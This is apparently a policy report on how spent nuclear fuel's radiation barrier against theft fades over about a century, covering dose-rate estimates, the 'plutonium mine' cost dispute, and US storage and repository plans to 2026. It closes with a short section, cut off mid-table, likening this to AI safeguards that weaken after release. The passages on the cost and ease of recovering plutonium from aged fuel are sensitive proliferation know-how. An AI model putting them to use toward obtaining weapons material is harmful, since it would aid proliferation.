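By the time a spent fuel assembly is 30 years old, caesium-137 is the main source of its radiation dose. Caesium-137 emits almost no gamma rays itself, but most of its decays produce barium-137m, an excited form of barium that emits a gamma ray within minutes. Pergreffi and colleagues attributed 93.9 percent of the dose from a 30-year-old assembly to barium-137m. The assembly contains only 44 micrograms of barium-137m at that age, but its 289 grams of caesium-137 constantly produce more, so the barium's radiation fades only as fast as the caesium does. Most of the remaining dose comes from europium-154 and yttrium-90, a short-lived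 product of strontium-90.

The next table shows the change for the Nuclear Energy Agency's MOX assembly, which had a burn-up of 45,000 megawatt-days per ton. The caesium figures are rough estimates based on the assumption that caesium-137 supplies 90 percent of the dose at age 30. This share is slightly smaller than in the uranium assembly because MOX contains more europium-154.

| Age | Dose rate at one metre (sieverts per hour) | Estimated part from caesium-137 | Other main sources |
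|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 237 | 11 (5%) | Zirconium-95, niobium-95, caesium-134, products of cerium-144 and ruthenium-106 |
| 3 years | 49 | 11 (22%) | Caesium-134, products of cerium-144 and ruthenium-106 |
| 10 years | 14 | 9 (63%) | Caesium-134, europium-154, cobalt-60 |
| 30 years | 6.4 | 5.7 (90%) | Europium-154, yttrium-90 |

The total radiation falls by 97 percent between six months and 30 years, while the part from caesium-137 only halves. Most of the early radiation barrier therefore comes from isotopes that decay faster than caesium-137.

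### The decay equation

Each nuclide decays independently at its own rate, so the dose rate at a fixed distance is a sum of exponentials:

*D*(*t*) = Σ *D*ᵢ (1/2)^(*t*/*T*ᵢ)

Here *t* is the time since discharge, *D*ᵢ is the dose rate from nuclide *i* at discharge, and *T*ᵢ is its half-life. For a short-lived product such as barium-137m, *T*ᵢ is the half-life of the parent that replenishes it.

The MOX assembly's dose rate has no single half-life because it is the sum of contributions from isotopes that decay at different rates. It halves about every 1.1 years between the ages of six months and 3 years, every 4 years between ages 3 and 10, and every 17 years between ages 10 and 30. As the shorter-lived isotopes decay away, the halving time approaches caesium-137's half-life of 30.2 years.

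How soon a faster term becomes negligible depends on its half-life relative to that of caesium-137. The ratio between the two contributions itself halves every

1 / (1/*T*ᵢ − 1/30.2) years.

The contribution of caesium-134 relative to caesium-137 halves in a little over two years, so after 30 years it has fallen roughly ten-thousandfold. The relative contribution of europium-154 takes about 12 years to halve, which is why europium still supplies a few percent of the dose at age 30. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, so close to that of caesium-137 that its relative contribution stays nearly constant and it barely affects the rate of decline.

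Durán and colleagues found that after about 20 to 30 years, the dose rate approximately follows the decay of caesium-137, and continues to do so for a very long time. Radulescu (2011), in *Radiation Transport Evaluations for Repository Science*, calculated dose rates at the surfaces of several disposal and storage containers for fuel with a burn-up of 60,000 megawatt-days per ton. For a single assembly in a steel borehole canister, the highest dose rate on the side halved about every 30 years as the fuel aged from 60 to 300 years.

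After that, a single exponential no longer describes the decay. The dose rate at the side of the canister fell from 5.3 rad per hour at 300 years to 0.2 at 600, and the later figure is nearly forty times what the decay of caesium alone would have left. The dose rate then stayed near that level for thousands of years and later rose somewhat, because plutonium, uranium and their radioactive decay products outlast the caesium. This remaining radiation is hundreds of times weaker than the self-protection threshold, so it doesn't affect when the fuel stops qualifying as self-protecting.

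### The crossing time

Once caesium-137 dominates, the sum reduces to one term. If the dose rate is *D*₀ at age *t*₀, then at any later age *t*

*D*(*t*) ≈ *D*₀ (1/2)^((*t* − *t*₀)/*T*),

where *T* is 30.2 years. The fuel crosses a threshold *H* when *D*(*t*) equals *H*. Dividing both sides by *D*₀ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

crossing age = *t*₀ + *T* × log₂(*D*₀/*H*).

The logarithm counts how many times the dose rate must halve to reach the threshold, and each halving takes one half-life.

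The benchmark's uranium assembly, a pressurised-water reactor design with a burn-up of 33,000 megawatt-days per ton, had an average calculated dose rate of 5.8 sieverts per hour at age 30. The logarithm of 5.8 to base 2 is 2.54, so the simple formula has the dose rate falling to 1 sievert per hour after another 77 years, at an age of about 107. The French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission, one of the participants, tracked all the nuclides and obtained a similar result, about 1 sievert per hour at 100 years.

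The formula can put the crossing much too late if the starting dose rate comes from younger fuel. The same assembly gave 32.2 sieverts per hour at 3.7 years. Treating all of it as caesium-137 would put the crossing at 155 years, almost half a century too late. The starting figure should therefore come from fuel at least 30 years old, or include only the caesium part of the dose. The starting dose rate and the threshold must also refer to the same distance without shielding, and the answer should be less than about 300 years.

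The crossing time depends on the logarithm of the dose rate, so moderate errors in the dose rate have a relatively small effect on it. An estimate twice the true dose rate puts the predicted crossing 30 years too late, and one 25 percent too high puts it about 10 years too late. Dose rates that differ by a factor of several can therefore give fairly similar crossing times.

### The Livermore and Sandia estimates

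The most influential dose figures come from *Dose rate estimates from irradiated light-water-reactor fuel assemblies in air*, by Lloyd, Sheaffer and Sutcliffe of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (1994). They found that the dose rate from a typical assembly falls about tenfold between the first and fifteenth years. The dose rate from caesium-137 alone would fall only 27 percent in that time.

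Pergreffi and colleagues report Livermore dose rates for pressurised-water fuel with a burn-up of 30,000 megawatt-days per ton. At one metre, the rate was 198 sieverts per hour after one year, 13.0 after 30 years and 7.9 after 50. A tenfold fall from the first-year figure gives about 20 sieverts per hour at 15 years. The Livermore paper put the time to a lethal dose from fuel of that age at "several minutes".

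The one-term formula puts the fuel below the threshold at 142 years when calculated from the Livermore figure for age 30, and at 140 years when calculated from the figure for age 50. Durán and colleagues extended the Livermore curves to 200 years and found a similar result for pressurised-water fuel, which would fall below the threshold after 120 to 150 years. Boiling-water fuel would fall below it after about 100 years.

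Their own new calculation gave lower dose rates, which fell below the threshold after only about 70 years. In *Security Issues for Long-Term Storage of Used Fuel* (2011), Durán, Wyss and Jaeger then reported a range of 70 to 120 years for low-burn-up fuel (20,000 to 35,000 megawatt-days per ton). This is the estimate usually associated with Sandia National Laboratories, where all three worked.

By the one-term formula, fuel that crosses the threshold at an age of 70 to 120 years must emit between 2.5 and 7.9 sieverts per hour at age 30. The Livermore figures for age 30 are 13.0 and 15.2 sieverts per hour, the second for a burn-up of 35,000. At least four things help to explain the gap.

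Fuel type probably matters a good deal. The dose at a given burn-up is roughly proportional to the amount of uranium in the assembly, which has ranged from 130 to 200 kilograms in boiling-water assemblies and from 220 to 490 kilograms in pressurised-water ones. The National Academies panel's reference assemblies gave 500 and 800 rem per hour at age 30, a difference that shifts when the dose crosses the threshold by about 20 years. Gray and McKibben's figures for the two types would shift it by about 34 years.

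Burn-up has a similar effect because the amount of caesium-137 rises almost in proportion to it. Fuel with a burn-up of 20,000 megawatt-days per ton should cross the threshold about 22 years before otherwise identical fuel at 33,000. The lower end of Sandia's range therefore seems quite plausible for a boiling-water assembly or a lightly used pressurised-water one.

Where the dose rate is measured can matter even more. The Livermore figures apply at one metre from the centre of the assembly, in the direction of the highest dose rate. Measuring one metre from the surface instead would add about 10 centimetres to the distance, and the dose rate would fall below the threshold perhaps 4 to 9 years sooner. One metre from the ends, the dose rate is apparently about 10 percent of the central value at the top and 22 percent at the bottom, so it would fall below the threshold between 66 and 100 years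 earlier there than beside the middle. The NRC's rule refers to the dose rate near "any accessible surface", so on a strict reading an assembly might stop qualifying while the dose rate at its sides was still well above the threshold.

None of this explains why newer calculations give much lower dose rates even for pressurised-water fuel with nearly the same burn-up, at the same distance from the middle. The Nuclear Energy Agency traced at least part of the difference to the Livermore method, which used a shielding-design program called MicroShield and deliberately high values for the radiation that air scatters back towards a person. This is sensible when the aim is to protect workers, because a shield that is somewhat too thick does no harm. But when judging whether radiation will keep a thief away, overestimating the dose makes the material look safer from theft than it is.

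The benchmark's best estimates were two to three times lower than the Livermore ones, enough to bring the crossing forward by 30 to 48 years. This seems to be the most important reason for the difference, and it puts typical pressurised-water fuel well within Sandia's range. The top of that range may still reflect the older Livermore curves.

Measurements also support the lower figures. In 1981, General Electric measured dose rates from spent assemblies in air at its storage facility in Morris, Illinois. The French and American calculations were 10 to 25 percent below those measurements. Comparisons with two assemblies from the Turkey Point reactor in Florida were less consistent, but calculations and measurements generally agreed to within about 30 percent. The best estimates may therefore be somewhat too low, which would add 5 to 13 years to the crossing time, but they are unlikely to be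 too low by a factor of two or three.

Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from how dose is defined. Analysts use standard factors to convert a flow of gamma rays into a dose, and the American Nuclear Society revised its set in 1991. For the same 30-year-old assembly, Pergreffi and colleagues obtained 5.2 sieverts per hour with the 1977 factors and 4.1 with the 1991 factors. With the newer factors, the calculated dose rate falls below the threshold about ten years earlier, although the radiation is the same.

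The crossing ages in the table are this report's own calculations, made by applying the one-term formula to several published dose rates at age 30. The "burn-up" column is in thousands of megawatt-days per ton.

| Fuel and source | Burn-up | Dose rate at age 30 (sieverts per hour) | Crossing of 1 sievert per hour (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised-water, Lloyd and colleagues | 30 | 13.0 | 142 |
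| Pressurised-water, Lloyd and colleagues | 35 | 15.2 | 149 |
| Pressurised-water, National Academies reference | 33 | 8.0 | 121 |
| Boiling-water, National Academies reference | 33 | 5.0 | 100 |
| Pressurised-water, Nuclear Energy Agency | 33 | 5.8 | 107 |
| The same assembly with 1991 conversion factors, Pergreffi and colleagues | 33 | 4.1 | 92 |
| Pressurised-water MOX, Nuclear Energy Agency | 60 | 11.1 | 135 |

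For ordinary pressurised-water fuel at about 33,000 megawatt-days per ton, the dose rate seems most likely to fall below the threshold between roughly 90 and 120 years. The lower dose rates also mean that a lethal dose would take longer to receive than is commonly claimed. By the benchmark's estimates, fifteen-year-old fuel of this kind would give roughly 9 sieverts per hour, which would deliver a lethal dose in about half an hour. The National Academy of Sciences' figure of more than 2,000 rad per hour at that age closely matches the Livermore result and is probably too high for the same reason.

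### Fuel with a higher burn-up

Most of these estimates are for fuel that was irradiated for less time, or at lower power, than newer fuel. *Fuel Assembly and Irradiation Parametric Study* (Alpan, Hiscox and colleagues, 2025) reports that American operators are increasingly interested in longer fuel cycles with fewer refuelling outages and fewer discharged assemblies. These cycles require a higher burn-up.

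If the dose rate at age 30 rises in proportion to burn-up, the benchmark's uranium assembly would give about 10.5 sieverts per hour at 60,000 megawatt-days per ton, compared with 5.8 at 33,000. It would then cross the threshold at about 133 years instead of 107, close to the 135 years for the MOX assembly in the table, which had a burn-up of 60,000. Some of the similarity is accidental, because uranium and MOX fuel produce different mixtures of fission products.

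Higher burn-up therefore lengthens the period of self-protection, but each doubling of the energy obtained from an assembly adds only about 30 years. A second doubling would require burn-up far beyond that of present fuel.

### The effect of a tenfold higher threshold

Raising the threshold works in the opposite direction. The difference between the crossing times for thresholds *H* and 10*H* is

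*T* × log₂(*D*₀/*H*) − *T* × log₂(*D*₀/(10*H*)) = *T* × log₂(10) ≈ 30.2 × 3.32 ≈ 100 years.

While caesium-137 dominates the dose, the dose rate takes the same time to fall by a given factor for every fuel, whatever its starting value. Radulescu's figures for the side of a 32-assembly storage canister fall about tenfold per century, from 2,100 rad per hour at 100 years to 210 at 200 years and 22 at 300 years.

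Fuel that takes 120 years to fall below 100 rem per hour should therefore take around 20 years to fall below 1,000 rem per hour, the level that the NRC staff suggested in 2009. It would actually take slightly longer, because europium-154 and other nuclides still add to the dose at that age. Even so, the higher threshold would shorten the period of self-protection by about five-sixths.

For fuel that crosses the existing threshold at 70 years, the formula gives minus 30. The result is negative because the caesium-137 in that fuel gave only about 5 sieverts per hour on the day of discharge, which is below the higher threshold of 10. The fuel stays above the higher threshold only while shorter-lived nuclides make up the difference, probably for less than ten years.

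The same caution applies to the still higher thresholds that regulators and researchers have discussed. The MOX assembly in the first table falls below 100 sieverts per hour in less than two years and below 50 after about three. At these dose rates, the half-life of caesium-137 is nearly irrelevant, and an analyst has to add up the contributions of many nuclides.

### Two barriers that fade within years

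Research reactor fuel, for example, loses its radiation barrier much sooner than power reactor fuel because its small assemblies contain little caesium-137 in total.

Pond and Matos (1995), in *Photon Dose Rates from Spent Fuel Assemblies with Relation to Self-Protection*, calculated how long typical research reactor assemblies with fuel plates about 60 centimetres long stay above 100 rem per hour at one metre. In one example, an assembly that began with 280 grams of uranium-235 and used up 40 percent of it stayed above that dose rate for six to nine years after discharge, depending on its average operating power. If it used up 60 percent, it stayed above that rate for 15 to more than 20 years.

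Pond and Matos found that the detailed irradiation history also affects the dose rate for about two years. After that, it has almost no effect, and the assembly's average power is enough to estimate the dose rate. A reactor operator can therefore estimate the later dose rate from a few records, but would need the actual operating history to do so for recently discharged fuel.

Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10 gray per hour, shortens the period from years to months. Dalnoki-Veress puts the time above this threshold at less than five months, assuming a power density above 1 megawatt per kilogram of uranium-235. These results are consistent because short-lived fission products keep the fuel above the higher threshold only soon after discharge. Once they decay, the weaker field that remains can meet the lower threshold for another decade or two.

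The other example has almost no long-lived radiation. Some proposed methods of recycling spent fuel would keep the plutonium mixed with the other transuranics (elements heavier than uranium) and certain fission products. Supporters argued that the mixture would be more radioactive than pure plutonium and so harder to misuse.

Kang and von Hippel (2005), in *Limited Proliferation-Resistance Benefits from Recycling Unseparated Transuranics and Lanthanides*, tested this claim by calculating the dose rate one metre from a one-kilogram ball of the metal. Transuranics alone, from 20-year-old uranium fuel with a burn-up of 53,000 megawatt-days per ton, gave only about half a millisievert per hour, roughly 1/2,000 of the threshold. Keeping plutonium with the other transuranics therefore creates almost no radiation barrier.

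Cerium-144 can create one, but only briefly. At discharge, the cerium in one kilogram of transuranics, together with its short-lived product praseodymium-144, gives about 8.2 sieverts per hour. Its half-life is 0.78 years, so the same formula as before gives

0.78 × log₂(8.2) ≈ 2.4 years.

The metal's dose rate falls below the threshold of 1 sievert per hour a little more than two years after the fuel leaves the reactor, and below 0.1 sievert per hour within five years. Caesium-bearing fuel with the same starting dose rate would stay above the threshold for about 90 years.

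Europium-154 would last longer. Its dose rate of 2.3 sieverts per hour at discharge would by itself keep the metal above the threshold for more than ten years, but the recycling process that Kang and von Hippel examined removes europium from the product.

The cerium barrier could still be useful if a plant recycled fuel almost immediately. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory had assumed a delay of only 100 days for a reactor with its own recycling plant, and calculated 10 sieverts per hour from a new fuel assembly. This is a reasonable argument for rapid recycling on site, but that barrier would fall tenfold in about 2.6 years if cerium supplied it. Older fuel could not be used to recreate it, because less than one part in 7,000 of the original cerium-144 remains after ten years, and the average age of American spent fuel was already more than a decade in 2005.

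## Old spent fuel after the radiation has faded

Typical power reactor fuel falls below the self-protection threshold about a century after discharge, but it remains dangerous to handle for much longer. In *Long-Term Safeguards for Plutonium in Geologic Repositories*, Peterson (1996) defined "old" spent fuel as fuel aged more than 300 years. He expected its dose rate at one metre to be less than 1 rad per hour, low enough for people to handle it directly for considerable periods.

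His starting dose rate of 2,000 rad per hour at age 15 would take about 345 years to fall to 1 rad per hour if it halved every 30.2 years. The Nuclear Energy Agency's lower dose rates reach that level at about 307 years, so 300 is a reasonable round number. By then a person one metre away would receive a lethal dose only after at least 450 hours, and other barriers would have to provide most of the protection.

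### The barriers that remain

An assembly's mass hardly changes with age, but the assembly becomes easier to cut up as its radiation fades. The National Academy of Sciences panel noted in 2000 that the radiation field makes cutting harder, and it considered the difficulty of reducing mass and radiation on site highly important against theft. Fading radiation therefore also weakens the protection that an assembly's mass provides.

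Dilution, one of the barriers that the panel weighted most heavily against theft, lasts much longer than the radiation. A typical assembly in Peterson's account contains 4.7 kilograms of plutonium in 520 kilograms of fuel, or about 0.9 percent. His isotopic figures imply that roughly a tenth of the plutonium decays in the first 300 years, so getting a given quantity would then require slightly more fuel. He estimated that the plutonium would take over 200,000 years to decay to the low concentrations found in reprocessing waste.

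Chemical separation also remains necessary however old the fuel is, but it becomes easier because old fuel requires much less shielding and remote handling. As a rough guide to the difference, IAEA inspectors assume for planning that turning plutonium in irradiated fuel into weapon components takes one to three months, compared with one to three weeks for plutonium in an unirradiated mixture. Lyman and Feiveson (1998), in *The Proliferation Risks of Plutonium Mines*, thought that aged spent fuel belonged with the unirradiated mixtures, although workers would still need protection from neutrons, from inhaled or swallowed alpha emitters and from accidental chain reactions.

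As spent fuel ages, some of the signals used to detect it fade faster than others. *Spent Fuel Analysis and Decay Data* (2026), a set of slides on Sandia's website, lists gamma emission and spontaneous fission, which releases neutrons, as the main signatures for detecting spent fuel. The gamma signal fades as the caesium decays, while the plutonium's own neutron emission declines only slightly over 20,000 years.

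As spent fuel ages, it also loses krypton-85, a radioactive gas that reprocessing plants release and that Peterson said had revealed a good deal about past plutonium production. Its half-life is 10.8 years, so less than 0.2 percent remains after a century, compared with about a tenth of the caesium-137. A plant that processes weakly radioactive fuel also needs less shielding and is less conspicuous.

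But the panel pointed out that detection also depends on the scale of the work, including its floor space, electricity use, supplies and duration, and dilution keeps that scale large. Detection depends on sensors as well, so governments can strengthen this barrier later without doing anything to the fuel.

The isotopic composition of the plutonium in spent fuel shifts somewhat towards weapons-grade as the fuel ages. In Peterson's figures, the share of plutonium-239 rises from 60 to 68 percent between 10 and 300 years after discharge. Plutonium-240 rises from 24 to 27 percent, while plutonium-241, with a half-life of 14.4 years, almost vanishes.

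According to the panel, plutonium from typical spent fuel produces about six times as much heat as weapons-grade plutonium, 16 times the gamma dose at its surface and nearly seven times as many neutrons. Peterson found that the disadvantages in heat and gamma radiation disappear in plutonium from old fuel, but the higher neutron emission remains. The panel had given the isotopic mixture little weight as a barrier to terrorist groups, so this change matters mainly for states.

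### Decay and the spread of skill

Most of these changes follow from half-lives, so analysts can predict them centuries ahead. Errors come mainly from the starting dose rate and shift the predicted dates by decades at most. The spread of skill in handling and reprocessing spent fuel weakens the same barriers, but analysts can't predict it from half-lives.

The strength of the chemical barrier depends heavily on skill. The panel rated the same fuel's chemistry as a high barrier to a terrorist group but a low one to a host nation with its own plants. If a state built the plants and gained the experience of an established nuclear power, the chemical barrier it faces could fall from high to low within a decade or two, even if the fuel's radiation had barely changed.

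It is hard to measure how far reprocessing skill has spread. Peterson counted eight countries that planned in the mid-1990s to reprocess all their spent fuel, but a country can plan this without having its own plant. Skill can also decline when plants close and specialists retire. Governments can influence the spread of skill through export controls and their own choices about reprocessing, but they cannot control the decay of caesium.

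Better technology could make spent fuel easier to exploit for weapons material but less attractive relative to other sources, because it can make those easier to exploit too. Lyman and Feiveson, for example, expected the cost of enriching uranium to fall significantly.

The National Academy of Sciences panel had both causes in mind when it advised society to strengthen engineered and institutional barriers over time. These barriers should eventually include a monitored geologic repository.

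The panel set no timetable. One could be based partly on radioactive decay. For example, a regulator could require a security review when fuel is 70 years old. The spread of reprocessing skill would instead require regular reassessment, probably with some margin for error, because improving a site's protection can take years and a new reprocessing capability may stay secret for some time.

### The dispute over plutonium mines

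Buried spent fuel is still surrounded by rock as its radiation fades. Peterson, a nuclear engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that the rock would be a sufficient barrier. He argued that a repository of old fuel could become a cheap source of plutonium, an idea that became known as the "plutonium mine".

Peterson thought that a country with a continuing nuclear power programme would have easier ways to obtain weapons material than mining buried spent fuel, and would probably recycle that fuel anyway. He was mainly worried about countries without nuclear weapons that had given up nuclear power but still had a repository. As many as 25 countries might build repositories for spent fuel, and even one that served a single reactor could contain more than 10,000 kilograms of plutonium.

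Lyman, then at the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington, and Feiveson, at Princeton University, replied that mining a repository for plutonium would be attractive only in an "extremely narrow" range of conditions. They proposed a "material production standard", under which recovering the plutonium should be essentially as difficult as obtaining weapons material from the least accessible alternative, such as a new production reactor.

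Like the spent fuel standard, this benchmark is relative. But it compares buried fuel with new production, so it does not become easier to meet as civilian fuel loses its radiation. It would become easier to meet only if new production became easier, for example through cheaper enrichment.

The two sides disagreed most about costs. The table gives their estimates for a programme that produces about 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, with Peterson's in 1992 dollars.

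| | Peterson | Lyman and Feiveson |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching old fuel in a repository | $2.5–7.4 million | More than $100 million |
| Separating the plutonium | $16–50 million for old fuel, with capacity for 700 kilograms a year | $50–150 million for recently discharged fuel |
| New reactor and its fuel supply | $1.0–2.2 billion | $350–800 million |
| Equivalent uranium enrichment | No estimate | $100–500 million |
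| Time needed for mining | Less than a year | Several months at a minimum, more likely two years or longer |

Peterson's low figure for access is based on a single narrow tunnel. Lyman and Feiveson answered that such a tunnel would usually miss the fuel, and that repeated attempts would cost about $250 million on average. Their argument depends on the miners not knowing where the fuel is, which is more plausible for outsiders than for the state that built the repository.

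Their estimate of more than $100 million is for reopening the repository properly. They scaled it down from a planned Swedish repository that would cost about $1 billion and take in 2.8 tons of plutonium a year. Scaling in strict proportion would give only $36 million, so they must have assumed that a smaller mine costs more per kilogram. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes the figure quite uncertain.

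Both sides based their cost estimates for a new reactor on work by the US Office of Technology Assessment. Peterson's total is nearly three times as high, apparently because he scaled up the cost of uranium mining and fuel production from a much smaller reactor.

Even on Lyman and Feiveson's figures, mining a repository could cost less than building a new reactor. Their argument against mining is stronger when they compare it with enrichment, which might cost no more, and when they consider how likely mining is to be noticed. They also conceded that mining might be more efficient for a state that wanted several tons of plutonium a year. Burying the packages deeper or spacing them farther apart could remove that advantage, but would make disposal more expensive.

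Both sides thought that governments would have to keep monitoring a repository after sealing it. In 1988 an IAEA advisory group found that spent fuel never becomes "practicably irrecoverable", the condition for ending safeguards, even after a repository closes. Peterson quoted an article in the agency's bulletin that called this troubling. Indefinite monitoring burdens future generations, which waste disposal is supposed to avoid, and nobody can know how much money to set aside for a task of unknown length.

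Lyman and Feiveson considered the burden of monitoring repositories reasonable. If nuclear power continued, repositories would be only a few of the many sites inspectors had to watch. If it ended, inspectors would still have to look for secret production of weapons material, which could be almost anywhere. Watching a known repository by satellite would be much easier than that search.

This is a good answer as long as some inspectorate exists. It does not cover the periods of instability that Peterson also had in mind, when borders shift and monitoring may stop. A sealed repository would still keep small groups out for a while then, but would do less to stop a state.

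### Fission or monitored storage instead of burial

Some opponents of burial wanted to destroy the plutonium. In 1995 Glenn Seaborg, one of its discoverers, attacked the assumption that leaving spent fuel intact avoids the risk of proliferation. A panel of the American Nuclear Society that he chaired argued that only using plutonium as fuel could eliminate this risk in the long term. Others wanted to keep the fuel in monitored, retrievable storage while engineers developed ways to fission the plutonium.

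Peterson sympathised with parts of this view, though he did not reject repositories. He wanted governments to build as few repositories as possible and to keep the fuel retrievable until permanent replacements for fossil fuels were in use at full scale. A later generation might need the energy or decide that the plutonium was too dangerous to leave in the ground. He also called for studies of fuel cycles that remove most of the plutonium from the waste.

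The main objection to eliminating plutonium by fission is the size of the undertaking. Lyman and Feiveson estimated what it would require for American spent fuel, which then amounted to 35,000 tons and was growing by about 2,000 tons a year. Each ton contains about 10 kilograms of plutonium and other transuranics, so over 40 years the total would be

350 + (40 × 20) = 1,150 tons of transuranics.

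One large fast-neutron reactor could consume about 30 tons of transuranics in a 40-year lifetime, so the programme would need nearly 40 such reactors, along with four reprocessing plants as large as Britain's THORP. By the same calculation, the 95,000 tons of spent fuel in storage in 2026 contain 1,750 tons of transuranics and would require about 58 reactors. The work could take hundreds or thousands of years, depending on how much of the plutonium a government wanted to destroy.

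During that time, the plants would be separating plutonium or could be altered to do so. Inspectors would have to account for material moving through large processing plants, which Lyman and Feiveson considered less reliable than watching a sealed site. This seems a decisive objection to a programme justified only by the distant risk of mining, because the programme would create a greater risk much sooner. The objection is weaker if a country will reprocess its fuel for energy anyway.

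Monitored storage avoids that problem and keeps more options open. But the fuel's radiation keeps fading while it stays on the surface, so guards and physical barriers have to become stronger. Lyman and Feiveson argued that a sealed repository would compensate for the lost radiation. Removing aged fuel from one and converting its plutonium would almost certainly take more than a month, so the IAEA could keep the detection goal it uses for irradiated fuel. Indefinite storage is the better choice only if future governments can be relied on to keep paying for protection.

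### Sandia's work on storage beyond a century

The United States came to depend on long-term storage of spent fuel without really choosing to. After the government abandoned its planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the Department of Energy asked several national laboratories, including Sandia, to study how operators could store fuel safely and securely well beyond the terms of their existing licences. Licences initially ran for 20 years, and regulators had extended some to a total of 60.

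Durán and colleagues reported in 2010 that NRC guidance suggested planning for up to 300 years of storage. They later estimated that ordinary low-burn-up fuel would count as self-protecting for 70 to 120 years, or only 23 to 40 percent of that period. They recommended that regulators give no credit for self-protection when setting requirements for very long storage.

Without that credit, stored fuel could count as a Category I quantity of material under the NRC's rules, despite its bulk and dilution, and so need the strictest protection. Operators might have to plan for theft as well as sabotage. According to the paper, additional protection might be necessary, but security assessments should also consider the fuel's form and composition.

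In 2011, Durán and colleagues asked how much fuel would fall below each possible threshold and when, whether stored fuel would become a credible target for theft, and whether it would need a different kind of protection. They used a planning period of about 100 years, which makes the problem look less serious because much of the fuel would remain above the existing threshold for most or all of that time.

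To estimate the quantities, the team developed software that estimates each assembly's dose rate from its original uranium content, burn-up and discharge date. The user chooses a threshold, and the software identifies the fuel below it at one plant or across the country. It uses Department of Energy records of fuel discharged up to 2002 and projections up to 2014. The 2011 paper describes the method but gives no national totals.

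The tool's main advantage is that it gives a distribution of crossing times instead of a single one. Given the 70-to-120-year range, fuel discharged in 1970 would cross the existing threshold between 2040 and 2090, while fuel discharged in 2026 would cross it between 2096 and 2146. Fuel from both years could be at the same site. A regulator could use the tool to decide which sites to review first, although it cannot predict how skilled future thieves will be.

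The team was also concerned about "orphan" sites, where the reactor has closed and only fuel in dry casks remains. A store next to an operating reactor may come under the reactor's stricter security rules, but an orphan site has no operating reactor beside it. It also contains no newly discharged fuel, so its radiation barrier only weakens. The team doubted whether anyone could take institutional control for granted over such long periods.

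In its first assessments, analysts considered sabotage at a generic orphan site under present conditions, then examined how changes in the fuel might alter the results. They rated how difficult an attack would be to prepare and carry out, and compared it with attacks on other targets. This avoided having to estimate the very uncertain probability of an attack, but the ratings still depend on adversaries' capabilities, which become harder to judge with each decade.

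*Used Fuel Security* (Durán, Wyss and Blink, 2013) set priorities for further research. By 2016 much of the work concerned sabotage, including its consequences and simulations of guard forces, according to *Ongoing Research on Spent Fuel Security Topics* (Durbin and Lindgren, 2016). This emphasis was understandable, because sabotage is a more immediate danger than theft for fuel that is still highly radioactive. But the research did little to settle what should replace self-protection.

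### Storage and repository plans in 2026

The United States now has about 95,000 tons of commercial spent fuel in some 330,000 assemblies at 73 sites, according to Energy Analytics' *Unlocking U.S. Nuclear Growth Requires a Waste Strategy*. Reactors add about 2,000 tons a year. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) expects the present reactors to produce more than 180,000 tons in total. At the current rate, the total would reach 180,000 tons in about 2068. Fuel discharged in 1990 would then be 78 years old, and some of it might already be below the existing threshold.

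No permanent repository is available for this fuel. Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the only candidate in 1987, and the Obama administration ended its funding in 2011, as Utility Dive recounts. The site remains designated in federal law, but its licensing is suspended and it has no opening date, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*. Even if it opened, the existing stock would exceed its legal limit of 70,000 tons.

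In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to propose "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would combine waste facilities with other nuclear industry (Camacho, *After 16 years, DOE resumes search for nuclear waste solution*, 2026). In July, Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah signed non-binding agreements (AP, *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help*, 2026). The campuses could also include reprocessing plants.

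Lyman, now at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said in Straight Arrow's *The US has a nuclear waste problem* that the states would have to raise their own money. AP reported that some projects could receive federal loans. According to RadWaste & Materials Monitor, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, a federal advisory body, reminded the Department that month that the country still needed enough repository capacity for all its existing and future waste.

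The Department also plans to take ownership of the fuel and move it from more than 70 sites to one or more federal facilities. This could solve the orphan site problem and make stronger security more affordable, although it would require a lot of transport. If these facilities also reprocessed the fuel, they would separate plutonium from its remaining barriers and help keep reprocessing skills in use.

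The NRC has made little progress on new security rules for aging fuel. Its staff proposed new requirements for storage sites in August 2007 (NRC 2024). *NRC Tables ISFSI Security Rulemaking* (Harvey and Dillon 2015) reports that in 2015 the commissioners postponed that work for five years. The commissioners later refused a staff request to end the work.

In February 2026 the NRC (2026) abandoned three other planned rules, including one proposed in December 2007 on security and material accounting at a repository. It cited changed priorities under an order from President Trump, among other reasons, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). Dropping the repository rule has little immediate effect because the repository does not exist, and security orders issued after September 2001 had already strengthened protection at storage sites.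 But those orders responded to terrorism, not to the fading of the fuel's radiation, and the NRC has yet to adopt the kind of long-term plan that the 2000 panel recommended.

Finland is much further ahead with burial. It licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel in October 2026, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026).

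## AI safeguards that weaken over time

Spent fuel loses its radiation barrier because the material decays. An AI model is a file of numbers that does not decay, but its safeguards can still weaken because attackers learn from one another, computing and training get cheaper, and other developers publish models with similar abilities. After release, a developer can strengthen only the safeguards it still controls.

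### Protection in the model and around it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. In pretraining, the longest stage of training, the developer adjusts them until the model can predict text well across an enormous collection of documents. The model gains most of its knowledge here. Fine-tuning, which is much shorter, then shapes how it responds to people.

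Developers can build protection into the weights during pretraining or fine-tuning. They can filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Refusal training, a form of fine-tuning, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the model hard to retrain for harmful purposes.

Other safeguards are outside the model. Input and output filters are separate programs that block harmful requests and answers. Account checks limit what unknown users can do, and security measures keep outsiders from copying the model's weights. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counters cyber abuse by training its models to refuse, applying system-wide filters, and detecting misuse afterward. It also reserves the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted users.

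A developer can use all of these safeguards on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers and answers requests over the internet. Users of an open-weight model download the weights and run them on computers of their choice. The weights include only the trained-in protection, and nobody can make users add the filters and account checks.

| Safeguard | What it does | Does it travel with published weights? | Can the developer improve it after release? |
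|---|---|---|---|
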